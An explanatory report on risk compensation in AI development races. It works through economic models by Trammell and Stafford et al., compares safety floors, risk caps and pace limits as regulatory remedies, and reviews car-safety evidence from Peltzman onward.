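# Safety Floors, Risk Caps and Pace Limits as Remedies for Risk Compensation in AI Races

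## Why cheaper safety may not lower risk in a race

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The idea comes from the economics of accidents, where the usual starting point is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and states compete to build powerful AI systems. When a research advance makes these systems safer, a developer can keep its plans and face less risk, or it can take more risk by building a more capable system, releasing it more widely or moving faster. If every competitor takes more risk, the chance of a catastrophe may fall by much less than it would have if their plans had stayed the same, or may even rise.

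The three remedies are rules that bind every developer at once. A safety floor sets the minimum safety a developer must achieve. A risk cap forbids building or deploying a system whose risk exceeds a stated level. A pace limit restricts capability or the speed of research toward it. How well each remedy works depends on how risk compensation arises.

In this report, a disaster is an outcome that harms all the competitors, and usually everyone else, whichever developer causes it. The risk level is the probability of disaster. Capability, called performance in some models, is how powerful a system is or how widely its developer deploys it. Developers face a safety-performance tradeoff because, with their current knowledge, they can get a more capable system only by accepting a higher chance of disaster. Cheaper safety is any advance that eases this tradeoff, so that a system of the same capability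 carries less risk at the same cost.

Compensation comes in degrees. Suppose a planned system carries a 10% risk of disaster, and a new technique would cut that to 5% if the developer changed nothing else. Instead, the developer builds a more capable system. If the risk ends up at 7%, compensation is partial. At 10% it is full. At 12% it is more than full, and the safety advance has made disaster more likely.

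### A single developer

Risk compensation does not require a race. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell models an AI developer with no rivals and shows that the developer can take on enough extra risk to more than offset a safety improvement.

People outside the developer first do an amount S of safety work. The developer observes S and chooses a level of capability C. The system it deploys then either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Trammell sets the developer's utility at 0 if the catastrophe happens and at C + k if it does not. The constant k measures how much better the developer considers life without AI than the catastrophe. (Making utility linear in C costs nothing, because one unit of capability simply means the amount that is worth one more unit of utility to the developer.) For the probability of survival he takes

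P = exp(−C/S),

which equals 1 when C is zero, falls as capability grows, and rises with safety work at any positive capability. The developer therefore maximises

P(C + k) = exp(−C/S) · (C + k).

The derivative of this with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) · [1 − (C + k)/S].

The exponential is always positive, so the bracket settles the sign. More capability pays as long as C + k is below S, and it stops paying after that. The best choice is C = S − k, provided S exceeds k; with less safety work than that, the developer deploys nothing. Putting the best choice back into the survival function gives

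P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

With k = 0, the term containing S vanishes. Survival has probability 1/e, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. With k positive, more safety work makes k/S smaller and survival less likely. Only with k negative, when the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, does safety work reduce the risk. The formula gives these risk levels (1 − P):

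| Safety work S | Risk if k = −1 | Risk if k = 0 | Risk if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% | 0% |
| 2 | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% | 53% |
| 10 | 67% | 63% | 59% |

The right-hand column is disturbing because most people think a world without advanced AI is better than extinction. The pattern arises because the developer balances two proportions. One more unit of capability raises its utility by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. Doubling S halves the second proportion, so the developer expands until C + k has doubled. When k is positive, this requires C to more than double. Capability then grows proportionally more than safety work, and C/S, which determines the risk, goes up. Trammell illustrates this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be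 fewer crashes than there are now.

The developer acts rationally when it takes on risk to gain capability, because a given gain in capability now carries less risk. With k = 1, its expected utility rises from 1 to about 1.2 as S goes from 1 to 2, and to about 1.9 at S = 4. But its choice is a problem for everyone who bears the risk and doesn't share its view of what the capability is worth.

Full compensation can also occur without the exponential function. If survival has probability 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer chooses C = √(S/3) and the risk stays at one third whatever S is. Another function that Trammell offers, S/(C + S), does not support his claim as it stands. With no ceiling on capability, expected utility keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so the developer has no best choice. Only the direction of the effect carries over, and only under the condition he states, that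 safety work lets the developer have more capability at the same risk. An advance that makes medium-capability systems much safer but does little for the most powerful ones works differently, because it gives the developer a reason to stay at medium capability.

Extra safety work can also fail to lower risk when the developer misjudges how much has been done. Suppose the developer always believes that twice as much has been done as really has. It then chooses C = 2S − k. When k = 0, the developer expects a risk of 63%, but the true risk is about 86%, and more safety work leaves the true risk unchanged. If the developer's confidence grows faster than real safety does, compensation gets stronger.

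The order of moves matters much more. If the developer commits to C before the safety work arrives, the work lowers risk. In real development, safety work sometimes comes before that commitment and sometimes after, and any lag between a safety advance and the more capable system it encourages is a period of lower risk. This is one reason Trammell expects compensation usually to be only partial, despite his model. The lag also makes compensation hard to detect, because a safety researcher who sees no speed-up a month after publishing has learned very little about the long run.

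His other reason is that capability has limits. Suppose the developer cannot usefully go beyond some maximum M, because further capability is infeasible or not worth pursuing. For S between k and M + k, this limit has no effect. Past M + k, the developer stays at M, the survival probability is exp(−M/S), and further safety work lowers the risk. With k = 1 and M = 3, risk rises from 0 to 53% as S goes from 1 to 4, then falls to 26% at S = 10. Aviation seems to have followed the same path. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, there was little to gain from flying them more recklessly, and further safety work made each flight safer.

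### What rivalry adds

A race raises that ceiling. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, driving slightly faster can decide who wins, so drivers have much to gain from using the considerable speed they give up for safety. Studies of the sport have found especially strong risk compensation, and Trammell thinks drivers' distance from the ceiling explains much of the difference from ordinary driving. Likewise, a marginally better AI system may be worth the whole market to a developer with a close rival, though a lone developer may see little point in it.

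In a race, a disaster would harm every competitor and many bystanders, but each developer also counts only its own share of that harm when it decides how far to push capability. The developers' choices depend on one another, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each competitor, from which none could gain by changing only its own choice. The risk level at that point is the equilibrium risk. When safety gets cheaper, each developer has its own reason to raise capability, and a further reason because the others have raised theirs.

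Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, the developer with the highest score wins, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning and encourages its competitors to cut theirs. How much they cut depends partly on enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that firms that invest heavily in risk mitigation may be at a disadvantage against faster ones.

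*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that rivals' behaviour affects risk-taking. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step in the race, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when behind than when ahead. These findings were exploratory and came after the planned hypotheses had failed. In one of those failures, participants facing a maximum risk of 60% took no more Unsafe actions than those facing 90%. This counts against a simple theory of risk compensation, because people who ignore the level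 of risk would not respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of rivalry than for risk compensation, and the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe combined competition and risk compensation in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which they presented in an August 2022 working paper. The group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the app with a scenario in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and every company learns it, yet some years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. In the model, the breakthrough lets developers build safer systems at each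 level of performance, or higher-performing systems at the old level of safety. Developers trying to outdo each other choose higher performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

Developers cannot offset a safety improvement by raising performance if they are already at the model's performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. For them, the improvement lowers risk. Developers who start far below the boundary may compensate fully for a string of small improvements, and total safety begins to rise only when safety has become cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Safety research therefore lowers risk most directly among the developers who care least about safety, since they are the ones operating at the boundary. But if a safety technique also helps researchers build more powerful systems, the boundary can move and some compensation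 returns, as Modeling Cooperation points out, though probably less than when developers operate well below the boundary.

### Two states racing for one technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how a safety improvement can backfire between rivals. The full text is a draft marked as preliminary, so its exact thresholds deserve less weight than its mechanism. GovAI's public abstract states the main result in general terms. As long as rivals are leaving the most dangerous versions of a technology unused, risk compensation will shrink the benefit of making those versions safer, or turn it into a loss.

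Two states race to deploy a new technology, and the first to succeed gains a strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state may wait or deploy a version with any capability up to its knowledge level. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge ("full" deployment) carries a higher risk of disaster than deploying one level below ("partial" deployment), because the state understands the less capable version better. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and wins without risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than see a disaster.

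When both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to win or to cause a disaster. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. The other state gets its chance only if the first attempt fails without causing a disaster. A leader can therefore have reason to hurry both to win and to end the race before a less knowledgeable rival causes one.

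In the main example from Stafford and colleagues, one state starts at capability level 2 and the other at level 1. Each state below level 3 has a 25% chance of advancing per period, and partial deployment carries a 5% risk of disaster. A deployment at level 1 fails harmlessly half the time, and one at level 2 only 5% of the time. They vary the risk of full deployment from 5% to 50%. Because the game can have several equilibria, they plot the one with the lowest overall risk of disaster, so their results assume the states coordinate as well as they can.

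When enmity is 0.3, behaviour changes at two thresholds. In the table below, the behaviour and thresholds come from the paper, and the last column comes from solving the game at the paper's parameter values.

| Risk of each full deployment | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead; if the laggard catches up, both deploy partially | About 4% |
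| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys partially and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy fully | 9% to 10% |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy fully from the start | From about 18% down to 5% |

From top to bottom, the table shows what happens as safety research makes the most capable version less risky. When engineers reduce that version's risk from 22% to 16%, the overall risk rises from about 4% to about 17%, because two states that had been waiting now deploy everything they have. Further safety improvements lower the overall risk, since neither state can respond by deploying more. But even when the most capable version's risk is 5%, the lowest in the range, the overall risk is a little over 5%, which is still higher than when the danger of full deployment deterred both states.

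The jumps are large partly because the model has so few capability levels that a state cannot make a small change. With a continuous choice, the same pressure might make risk rise more smoothly, or might only keep it from falling. Modeling Cooperation treats a rise in total risk as an edge case of the other model and thinks it highly unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires both an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Trammell, by contrast, expects more than full compensation wherever developers prefer life without AI to disaster and are far from their ceiling. The two disagree about functional forms, which nobody has measured for AI. Both agree that competitors with room to expand will use up much of a safety gain, which is enough to make cheaper safety an unreliable way to lower risk.

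Higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the two-state race and often raises it. When Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.6, the peak in overall risk is higher, and full deployment has to be riskier before the states will hold back. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the danger between them. States on better terms have been cautious, and a modest improvement can tempt them to deploy more powerful versions.

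A race in which one state is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than a neck-and-neck race, because the laggard's only chance of winning soon is to deploy technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same capability at a lower risk. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the risks and the rate of progress, a race with a leader is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's less advanced technology are jointly high enough. A laggard with no real prospect of success stays out of the race, and in that case catching up increases the danger.

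These results hold up reasonably well under different assumptions. As the risk of full deployment increases, overall risk still rises and then falls if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, if there are more than two racers, or if no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. A newer model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by Drew Fudenberg and Koh and summarised by Gan (2026), gives a similar result. In it, two firms advance toward a rising safety threshold under a common hazard, and low risk sustains perpetual racing while high risk rules it out.

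### Whether developers are holding back

All of these models need developers who are holding back because of risk. A commenter on Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", with developers staying well short of what they would build if safety were no concern. The commenter saw no such restraint in AI and thought it might never come. If developers build as fast as they can regardless of risk, safety work can't lead them to speed up, so it simply makes AI safer. The commenter added that if developers do hold back in the future, the danger would come from whichever one most underestimates the risk. Much technical safety research helps developers form a common picture of how dangerous their systems are, so it might restrain that developer even while it makes building easier.

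Trammell largely accepted that the first point was true when he wrote. AI systems were then neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not keeping capability far below its ceiling. He expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks, because they would then have strong reasons both to want more capability and to hesitate. He was also glad to hear that much safety research mainly informs people about risk, and he saw the worry about compensation as a reason to keep it that way.

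By 2026 there were signs of the restraint he had in mind. In April the AI company Anthropic announced a system called Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public, saying it could become a powerful tool for hackers. In June the company released a version with guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) also reports that the launch came after the safeguards. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

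The Mythos release looks like risk compensation, because Anthropic followed a safety advance by releasing a more capable system that it would otherwise have held back. How much of the advance this offset is unknown, since there are no figures for the risk of the system with its safeguards or of whatever Anthropic would have released without them. But the objection that developers have no capability in reserve is harder to sustain now than when the commenter made it, because a company that withholds a finished system over its dangers has one it can release when safety becomes easier to achieve.

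## What a rule can fix: effort, risk or capability

A rule prevents risk compensation only if it limits what developers would otherwise change. In Trammell's one-developer model, where P = exp(−C/S), a regulator could set a limit on safety work (S), the probability of survival (P) or capability (C). The choice matters most at the next safety advance, because the developer will then adjust whatever the rule does not limit.

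### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What it requires | In the model | What a developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort mandate | A minimum of safety work or spending | S ≥ a set amount | Capability and pace, and so the risk |
| Safety floor | A minimum of safety achieved | P ≥ a set probability | Capability, if safety keeps up |
| Risk cap | No system with a risk above a stated level | 1 − P ≤ a set probability | Capability, if safety keeps up |
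| Pace limit | A maximum capability, or a maximum speed or amount of capability research | C ≤ a set amount | Safety work |

Any of these rules is binding if it changes what a developer does, because the developer would otherwise go past the limit.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, contains proposals of all three kinds. One is an effort mandate that would make companies use at least 25% of their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) for safety research and publish the results. Another is a risk cap that would forbid a company to incur more than, say, a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. The others are pace limits: a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, a requirement to devote at least 70% of compute to serving outside customers, and a ban on using models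 for AI research until nine months after their training ends.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, contains the kind of steps an effort mandate would require but does not enforce them. Each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop. A law could make the same steps compulsory and still let each company choose its own speed.

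A rule's name does not always show what the rule fixes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses "safety floor" for a minimum share of compute spent on safety research. Under the definitions above, this is an effort mandate, because a company could spend the compute without reaching any particular level of safety.

### When a floor is also a cap

If safety means the probability that no disaster happens, a safety floor and a risk cap are the same rule. Requiring at least an 80% chance of avoiding disaster is the same as forbidding a risk of disaster above 20%.

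Many safety standards measure something narrower, and then the two rules differ. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, a figure the AI Futures Project cites for comparison. An airline that keeps to this rate but doubles its flying hours doubles its expected failures. Some pollution limits have the same form. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* gives the example of new US power plants, which could emit at most 520 nanograms of sulfur dioxide per joule of fuel. This did not limit total emissions. In AI, a maximum failure rate per answer would be a safety floor of this narrower kind. A developer could meet it and still increase the total risk by deploying its system more widely.

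A risk cap also has to state the period it covers, because a monthly cap does not limit the number of months. In Gan's scenario, three companies together may incur a risk of about 4.9% a month, which would permit a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months. Actual risk can be much lower. The total is 8% under one policy that respects the cap, because monthly risk reaches the limit only at the very end. But the cap alone does not guarantee this, and Gan notes that a limit on cumulative risk would bound the probability of disaster directly.

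The number of developers matters for the same reason. If two developers each carry an independent 20% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one is 36%.

### Care and activity

Writers on AI regulation often sort rules by whether they govern outcomes or process. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes current AI standards as almost exclusively process-based. It proposes outcome-based standards, under which a public process would set an acceptable failure rate and a developer would have to show that its system met the standard before deploying it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a practical advantage of such rules is that a regulator only has to decide whether the system achieved the outcome. Under a standard such as "reasonable care", a court would have to judge an AI system by a test that compares people with other people.

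These are good reasons to prefer rules that target outcomes, but they don't show whether developers can compensate under those rules. A limit on the failure rate targets an outcome, yet a developer can still run the system more often. A pace limit requires neither a safe outcome nor any safety work, but it stops developers from responding to a safety advance by increasing capability.

Accident law offers a more useful distinction. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates how carefully people do something (the level of care) from how much they do it (the level of activity). Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to a pedestrian he injures. He therefore has a reason to drive carefully but no reason to consider the accidents his extra miles will cause, so he drives too much. Similarly, the fares of careful taxi drivers don't include the cost of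 accidents to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were, which gives them a reason to both take care and drive less.

An effort mandate resembles the negligence rule. A developer that has run the required tests and hired the required auditors has met its obligation and can still build as much capability as it likes. The mandate does limit crowding out, which Trammell distinguishes from risk compensation. In crowding out, a developer does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more. A binding minimum prevents the developer from cutting its own work below that level.

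Shavell's closing comments generalize the argument. The level of activity matters in his analysis only because the standard of due care omits it, and people would also choose badly on anything else the standard omitted. In his example, if due care covers only the precautions a company takes, the company will invest too little in research into better safety technology. The test for any AI rule is therefore whether developers can compensate by changing something it omits.

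This test can also reclassify an effort mandate as a pace limit if the mandate takes enough resources away from capability research. Requiring companies to devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research leaves up to 75% for capability research, but only 5% if they must also devote 70% to customers. A 95% minimum for safety research would leave the same 5%, and the AI Futures Project notes that a high enough safety minimum could slow development on its own. Even then, a limit on shares doesn't cap total compute, so a company could try to restore its old speed by investing in more, a possibility that Gan leaves out of his model.

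Shavell's driver ignores the danger to pedestrians when he decides how far to drive, so a device that protected them would not make him drive further. An AI developer, however, would suffer in a disaster too, so a safety advance gives it a reason to go further. Shavell's argument identifies the choice that a rule leaves open, and risk compensation explains why a safety advance would lead developers to choose more dangerously.

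Courts have a reason to leave activity out of the standard, Shavell says, because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce, and it is doubtful that they could. A pace limit requires a similar judgment about how capable AI systems should be. A risk cap avoids that judgment by letting each developer choose its own capability within the limit, but someone has to estimate the risk.

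Strict liability would avoid both problems if developers could pay for the harm, but they could not pay for a disaster that destroyed them along with everyone they owed. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that risks have to be assessed in advance, since assessment after the event is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

Limiting each company's activity may also not be enough. Shavell credits the legal scholar A. Mitchell Polinsky with observing that too many firms could then enter the market, so the standard would have to cover the whole industry's activity.

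### One developer under each rule

The comparison below is this report's calculation from Trammell's formulas. The developer has k = 1, so it prefers life without AI to the catastrophe. Safety work doubles from S = 2 to S = 4.

With no rule, capability triples from 1 to 3, so risk rises from 39% to 53%. An effort mandate that causes the doubling of safety work gives the same result, because the developer's choice in the model depends on how much safety work exists, regardless of who required it.

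Under a risk cap r, the developer must keep exp(−C/S) at or above 1 − r. Taking logarithms gives

C ≤ S · ln[1/(1 − r)].

For a 20% cap, the logarithm is about 0.223, so the developer can build up to 0.45 when S = 2 and up to 0.89 when S = 4. In both cases it would build more without the cap, so it builds up to the limit. Doubling S therefore doubles capability and leaves risk at 20%.

Under a pace limit of C ≤ 1, capability is 1 both before and after the safety improvement. The developer would have chosen 1 anyway at S = 2, so the limit begins to bind only as safety improves. Risk is 1 − exp(−1/S), which falls from 39% to 22%.

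| Rule | Capability at S = 2 | Risk at S = 2 | Capability at S = 4 | Risk at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, or a mandate that doubles S | 1.00 | 39% | 3.00 | 53% |
| Fixed risk cap of 20% | 0.45 | 20% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Pace limit of C ≤ 1 | 1.00 | 39% | 1.00 | 22% |
| Risk cap cut from 20% to 10% | 0.45 | 20% | 0.42 | 10% |

Trammell offers an analogy that helps explain the pattern. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes can buy more carrots without giving up any potatoes. The developer's two goods are capability and survival, and safety work reduces the risk to survival that comes with each unit of capability. A risk cap works like a fixed budget. When safety work halves the risk per unit of capability, the developer still takes all the risk the cap allows and gets twice as much capability. A pace limit fixes the amount of capability instead,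 so the developer takes less risk to reach it.

The model gives no reason to prefer a risk cap to a pace limit at any one level of safety work. The pace limit C ≤ 1 has the same effect as a 39% risk cap when S = 2 and a 22% cap when S = 4, so a pace limit acts as a risk cap that tightens whenever safety improves.

Gan finds a similar division in a more detailed model, in which a company splits its growing compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A ceiling on monthly risk lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of compute determine when each capability arrives and let the risk vary. In his scenario, the ceiling delays development by up to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and by 12 months if it is fully as productive. Under the fixed shares, development finishes in month 30 either way, and more productive safety research lowers the risk.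 Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not present the results as estimates.

His model also includes a danger that Trammell's cannot, since Trammell's does not include time. If safety research has no effect, the fixed shares raise the probability of disaster by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous systems.

### What a fixed cap does with a safety gain

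A binding fixed cap prevents risk compensation from raising risk. In the example, safety work that would have raised risk from 39% to 53% without the cap leaves it at 20%. But while the cap binds, later safety gains don't lower risk, because the developer converts all of them into capability.

Under a risk cap, companies can use an improvement in safety to build more capable systems, and some people will think this is a good use of it. The AI Futures Project lists as an advantage of risk caps that companies can advance when they have a strong case that their systems are safe. More time with capable systems could help people do safety research and improve institutions. The argument is weaker for people who tolerated a 20% risk only because a stricter limit would have meant giving up too much, because a safety improvement does not reduce their risk unless the rule changes.

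The regulator could tighten the cap as safety work doubles. Halving it to 10% would halve risk and lower capability only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.42. A cap of 10.6% would leave capability unchanged.

Better safety technology can make a stricter cap easier for the developer to accept. The developer's expected utility rises from about 1.16 under the 20% cap at S = 2 to about 1.28 under the 10% cap at S = 4. At S = 4, the regulator could cut the cap to about 5.4% before the developer became worse off than at the start. Safety research can therefore lower risk indirectly, but only if the regulator tightens the cap. The developer may still object, because keeping the 20% cap at S = 4 would give it 1.51. Its gain from breaking any given cap also grows as safety technology improves.

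A limit on capability doesn't need a new decision after each advance. Trammell mentions capping capability as one alternative to more safety work. A regulator could also combine the two rules. If it limited capability to 0.45 alongside the 20% risk cap, doubling safety work would lower the risk to 10.6% with no change in either rule.

This assumes that the cap binds before the safety advance and keeps binding afterwards. Under a 50% cap, the developer would start at 39% risk and compensate until the risk reached 50%. A cap can also stop binding later. Suppose the developer has no use for capability above 3. Under the 20% cap, its capability reaches 3 when S is about 13.4, and further safety work then lowers the risk.

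### A mandatory testing period

A mandatory testing period is harder to classify because it requires safety work, like an effort mandate, and delays the system, like a pace limit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a similar regime, in which an outside party would have to validate a company's test results before the company used a new model internally and again before it released the model to the public. The regime would set a lead time of 45 days before internal use and would not restrict training.

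Such a rule limits capability only if a system can fail the tests. Without a pass mark, the developer can train a system as powerful as it likes and deploy it when the 45 days are over. It may even plan a more ambitious system because it expects the tests to catch any problems. If the system must stay below a stated risk to pass, the rule includes a risk cap, and the waiting period gives testers time to measure the risk. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to the second version, since the evaluation concerns whether the company can use a finished model. How much it would limit risk depends on the standard the model must meet.

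How much a 45-day wait slows a developer's pace depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. If it can train its next model, a company that released a model every six months will still do so, with each release 45 days later than it would otherwise have been.

But if each model helps to build its successor, a wait before internal use can delay every generation. Over six generations, the delays could total 270 days. A test before internal use can therefore limit the pace of development when the same test before public release would not. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models used in AI research works this way, and it would have a larger effect if AI progress were fast. A fixed wait per model also gives developers a reason to build fewer models with a larger jump in capability each time, unless the rule limits that jump.

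Even a real delay lowers risk only in some circumstances. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. A pause at the start of the period he models lowers the probability of disaster by 4.7 percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends those 12 months operating a more dangerous system.

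An early pause is far more effective if the company moves its capability-research compute into safety research. In Gan's scenario, a pause with this shift cuts the risk from 75% to 20%. A testing period will come closer to that result if the tests produce knowledge that also makes later systems safer. A single 45-day testing period is much shorter than either of Gan's pauses, so the delay alone would do little to reduce risk.

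## Rules that require safety effort

An effort mandate makes developers do more safety work but leaves them free to build more capable systems. How much it lowers risk depends on how much of the added safety they offset by building such systems, and nobody has measured this for AI. The longest record of a comparable rule comes from cars. Since the 1960s, the US government has required manufacturers to fit safety devices, while drivers still choose how fast and how carefully to drive.

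### The dispute over car safety

The early federal rules covered seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that annual deaths on US roads would have been 20% higher without such devices. Those studies assumed that the devices did not change how people drove.

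In a 1975 study, Peltzman used trends in published death rates, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without car safety rules. He compared this with the actual number of deaths and found virtually no difference. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

Peltzman argued that drivers want what he called driving intensity. Speeding, following closely and taking chances at junctions save time but cause crashes. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so he has less reason to avoid intensity and chooses more of it. Pedestrians get no such protection, which is why researchers who look for risk compensation on the roads pay so much attention to deaths outside the car. However, part of the missing benefit may have had nothing to do with driving. Peltzman also allowed for people who would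 have bought safer cars without any law, and the rules would not have changed what those people bought.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's conclusion and the theory of driver behaviour behind it. He objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should be counted separately and had used poor proxy measures. When Robertson changed the model to account for the separate roles of cars and motorcycles in crashes, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. Separating them matters because a boom in motorcycling will increase rider deaths even if car drivers behave as before.

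Economists who repeated the exercise disagreed about the size of the offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or none. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an offset large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely.

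Decades later, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and said he would make an undergraduate redo it. He also said his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size, which is true of the economists above but not of Robertson.

### Seat-belt laws and airbags

Seat-belt laws offer a better test because US states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among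 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists showed no statistically significant change. They reproduced some earlier findings of risk compensation, but the effect became insignificant once they made their correction.

They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far below the federal government's figure of 5,536. Compensation could explain some of the shortfall, as could differences between people who buckle up only because of a law and people who already did.

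*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the study and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Laws that allow a fine only after a stop for something else had weaker effects. Most estimates again show no change in deaths outside the car. However, in three of the four analyses that gave more weight to populous states, switching from the weaker kind of law to the stronger was associated with more deaths outside the car, which is what risk compensation would produce.

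Airbags and antilock brakes gave a result closer to Peltzman's. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Government engineers had predicted that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20% and of death by up to 40%. The study found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

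This is weak evidence for a full offset. The original sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage and 32 with a possible or evident injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also did not observe how fast people drove. The evidence of a change in behaviour is more direct for antilock brakes. The Fraser Institute reports that drivers with them tended to follow the car in front more closely.

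Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why this simple question has been hard to settle. Most research on road safety uses police accident reports, which exist only when someone has crashed. The reports can show that a belted driver is more likely to survive a crash, but not how many crashes a device prevented or whether a belted driver was more likely to crash in the first place. Data on whole states avoid this problem but can answer only a few questions, because using them requires something like a law that takes effect in different states at different times.

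### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing removes many of these difficulties. The cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory, and researchers can follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather, as the economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, analysed NASCAR races from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. Making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to the study's conclusion, quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Total injuries still fell, according to another passage reproduced in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). If "10% safer" means that each accident is 10% less likely to injure someone, and accidents become 2% more frequent,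 injuries fall by about 8%.

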